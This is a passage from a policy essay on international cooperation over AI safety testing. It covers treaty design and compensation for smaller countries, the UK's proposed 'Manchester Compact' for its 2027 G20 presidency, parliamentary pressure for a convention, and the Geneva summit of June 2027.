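A treaty can also arrange compensation for countries that might otherwise reject the minimum. If a treaty required both countries in the earlier weakest-link example to spend 60 instead of 20, the large country would gain 70 units and the small one would lose 18, so the small one would refuse to sign. The large country should therefore pay it at least 18. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. The protocol combined common limits with restrictions on trade with non-members, and its members soon added a fund to cover poorer countries' costs.

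For a best-shot task, where the result depends on the strongest single effort, most governments should pay one or two strong institutes rather than each meet a common minimum. If a treaty obliged 20 governments to employ ten testers each, the world would have 200 testers and perhaps no team capable of finding the flaw that matters. Funding strong institutes means that small countries pay a large one, whereas for a weakest-link task, where the result depends on the weakest effort, money may have to go the other way.

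Governments need not put the most detailed duties in the first agreement. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes that they quickly agree on a general convention, with shared aims and a process for making decisions, and then add protocols on urgent subjects, including one on global risks to public safety and security. Negotiators did the same for the ozone layer, agreeing on a framework convention in Vienna two years before the Montreal Protocol.

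A treaty without the United States and China would miss nearly all frontier developers. Ho and colleagues expect monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and they leave open how to persuade countries to join. Some countries might join in return for access to advanced AI or a share of its benefits. The small number of developers makes agreement slightly easier, because a treaty on guarding model weights needs only the countries that store them. American and Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to want each other's most dangerous models kept secure. Even so, either government could decide that inspections would reveal too much.

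### When a government thinks the rules are mistaken

None of the five remedies would persuade a government that thinks a rule does no good. They make safety work cheaper, better rewarded or less likely to be done alone, but such a government doesn't want the work done. The value it places on that kind of protection (v in the two-government formula) is close to zero, so lowering the cost won't lead it to provide any. It would see money sent to the AI Office as wasted, and a conditional law as only postponing a mistake.

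A club could make staying out so expensive that a government sceptical of its rules joined anyway. That government would be joining for market access, and would probably enforce the rules as lightly as the other members allowed. If its doubts about a rule were correct, the club would have spread a bad rule. Evidence is the better way to settle such a disagreement, for instance a documented case in which one of the EU's duties made a frontier model safer outside Europe.

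### The Manchester Compact

Britain is making the most ambitious current attempt at an agreement. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He wanted common global principles and standards to provide transparency and access. The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea, but not Switzerland or Singapore.

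By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham offered to share the institute's expertise without mentioning payment in return, which is generous but leaves British taxpayers paying for even more of the world's testing.

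The compact's four guardrails are still aims rather than obligations. G20 governments decide by consensus, and their declarations aren't legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek guardrails but stresses that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, also lists pressure from technology companies, disagreements within Britain and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

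Britain has also put the agreement ahead of its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains. This looks like making a law conditional on other countries' agreement, but without drafting the law. Nobody knows how many countries would have to agree before ministers introduced a bill, or what the bill would contain. If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a bill ready for Parliament. Drafting the bill now, with a stated condition for it to take effect, would require few resources and make Britain's promise to act more believable.

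MPs are pressing for firmer arrangements. In September the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published questions for the leading developers, including what prevents a race to the bottom between countries and which international requirements should be mandatory (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). It opened a long-term inquiry in October after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and in November it asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. The committee thinks a convention would have to work alongside domestic law because each has limits by itself, but it can't commit ministers to any of this.

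### Geneva, June 2027

Governments will meet at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, halfway through the British presidency. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the meeting as the fifth international summit on AI governance and lists its priorities as using AI for prosperity and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. The Federal Council (2026) chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, to organise the summit. Many governments jointly fund CERN, so her experience there would be useful if anyone proposes a shared testing programme.

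*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that Switzerland, the summit's host, wants to keep international AI rules to a minimum, and its government has rejected a motion to start work on a binding treaty at the summit. Earlier summits also give little reason to expect a treaty. In Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign even a non-binding declaration.

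Governments could still adopt most of the other remedies under lean rules. They could agree in Geneva on which tests they will recognise, how institutes will warn each other about a dangerous model, and who will pay for tests in languages that the large institutes neglect. None of this needs a treaty, and Switzerland could offer the first contribution.
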